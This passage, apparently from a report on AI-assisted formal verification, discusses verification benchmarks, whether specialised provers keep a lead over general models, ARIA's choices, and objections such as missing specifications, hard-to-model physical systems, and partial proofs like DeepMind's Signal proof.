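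A specification of a shared protocol can serve more than one program. For example, WhatsApp and Google Messages also use the Signal protocol. A company that writes its own implementation needs a new proof, but it could start from the same specification of what the protocol must guarantee. The Ethereum Foundation is working on shared components for a similar reason. Its *Formal Verification and the $20M zkEVM Initiative* describes verifying the cryptographic parts that its planned defence against quantum computers depends on.

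*SPARK is now in the vericoding benchmark*, a forum post, describes a small but useful contribution, the translation of 26 Dafny specifications into SPARK, the contract-based version of Ada. An open general coding model running on a desktop computer solved 25 of them. The test harness rejects submissions that switch off checks, and also those for which the verifier generated no checks at all, a mistake the post's author had once made. The tasks are few and probably easy, but the results suggest that some verification no longer needs an expensive model.

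Software needs its own benchmarks because methods that succeed on mathematics can't be applied to it directly (announcement of a talk by Theodore Ehrenborg, in Lummis, 2026, *GSAI Seminar March 2026*). These benchmarks also need to be checked, as the errors in half of CLEVER's reference specifications show.

Problem sets such as AEGIS can supply training material. Funding for elaborate harnesses may lose its value sooner than funding for specifications, since the Verus agent helped o4-mini but held back stronger models.

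None of these proposals is entirely separate from general AI progress. Dalrymple expects AI companies to train their models on ARIA's open tools and examples. That would make the tools more useful, but it would also give the companies better training material, which a funder who wants to slow general AI might see as a drawback.

### How much time special training could buy

The case for training provers is strongest if the goal is a temporary lead. Goedel-Code-Prover led general models for about seven months, until EasyProver passed it in October 2026. DeepMind's Signal project took four weeks, so such a lead could in principle leave time to verify several components of that size before general models could do the same, if the specifications were ready.

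It is doubtful that the specialised provers' lead extends to whole systems. Goedel-Code-Prover led on short programs, and the public specialised provers did poorly on theorems from large Lean repositories. Metz also reports that training AI to verify code is much harder than training it for mathematics, because software is messier. Axiom, however, expects further gains once it trains its system on code.

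ARIA took the opposite view when it cancelled its competition. Dalrymple based that decision largely on METR's measurements of how long a software task general models can complete. These do not measure proof-writing, though the results since then have mostly supported his decision. Special training may still be worthwhile for organisations that need a small model on their own machines, for example because their code is secret.

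### Objections to verification at scale

**Most software has no specification.** The Indian Express quotes Bogdan Vasilescu, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, as saying, "You can't always specify what it means for computer code to be correct". Social media services are a typical example because they must handle whatever millions of users do.

Some useful properties need no special specification. For example, Verus requires a proof that each addition can't overflow, whatever the program is for. De Moura also suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification for a fast one. The earlier Lean example did this on a small scale, with plain recursion as the specification for the accumulator version. These methods work well for compression or cryptography, but they don't help much with a service whose designers can't describe the right behaviour even informally.

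AI can draft the missing specifications, but this may create a false sense of security, June Andronick and Gerwin Klein warn in Inc. Russia's report. They run the verification company Proofcraft, and Klein led the published proof of seL4. Some specifications also involve choices that no expert can settle alone. De Moura gives medical devices and voting systems as examples, and ARIA is funding research on how the people affected could agree on acceptable risks.

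**Few important programs are written in Dafny, Verus or Lean.** Developers can translate the code into a verifier's language, as Aeneas does for Rust, or rewrite it, as Claude did with zlib. The Signal project's agents instead described the processor's instructions in Lean and proved theorems about the compiled program, so the method doesn't depend on the source language. But the proof for one library took several million lines, and old business software rarely has a published protocol to check against.

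**The physical world and human behaviour are hard to specify formally.** Will Wilson, who runs the software-testing company Antithesis, says that proofs don't protect against hardware failures or users' mistakes. His company spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and its own tests then found faults in the verified code. Wilson has a commercial interest in testing, but his company's experience is consistent with the gap between proofs and running programs.

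ARIA proposes to prove statements about a model of the physical system. For example, engineers can show that a system settles down by finding a quantity that keeps falling as it moves, called a Lyapunov function, such as the energy of a pendulum with friction. It plays a similar role to the value in a `decreases` clause, which is used to prove that a Verus loop ends. AI could search for Lyapunov functions in systems too complicated for people to analyze, and a small checker could confirm them. The proof applies to the real system only if that system behaves like the model, so ARIA would add monitors that compare the model with incoming measurements, and a backup controller for when something goes wrong.

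Written rules such as tax codes are easier to formalise because they already look like specifications. Pramaana Labs says its system has never given "a confidently wrong verified answer". Even if that is true, the proof engine can't check whether the company has encoded the law correctly.

**Partial verification may be enough.** Heartbleed, a bug in one cryptographic library, exposed the private communications of millions of users, so proving a few shared components correct could prevent a lot of harm. HACMS supports this, since its verified components survived attacks on systems that were only partly verified. Inc. Russia reports that Vitalik Buterin, the creator of Ethereum, regards formal verification as an important defence against cyberattacks but not a solution to every problem.

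Partial proofs can also fit into ordinary development. *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*, by the verification company Cryspen, describes proofs of the core of one new Signal component. The proofs run automatically whenever engineers change the code and flag changes that might crash the program. Apple has had more trouble with maintenance. According to Inc. Russia, it verified a cryptographic library but has to be cautious about updates because the audits take so long.

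Users may mistake a partial proof for a guarantee of the whole product. DeepMind's proof covers Signal's encryption library compiled for one type of processor. Libnanews' *Signal* (2026) reports that the proof depends on about 26,000 lines of specification and machine description that people must trust, and on assumptions about the low-level cryptography. If an attacker added code to the app that copied messages before encryption, the proof's theorems would still hold.
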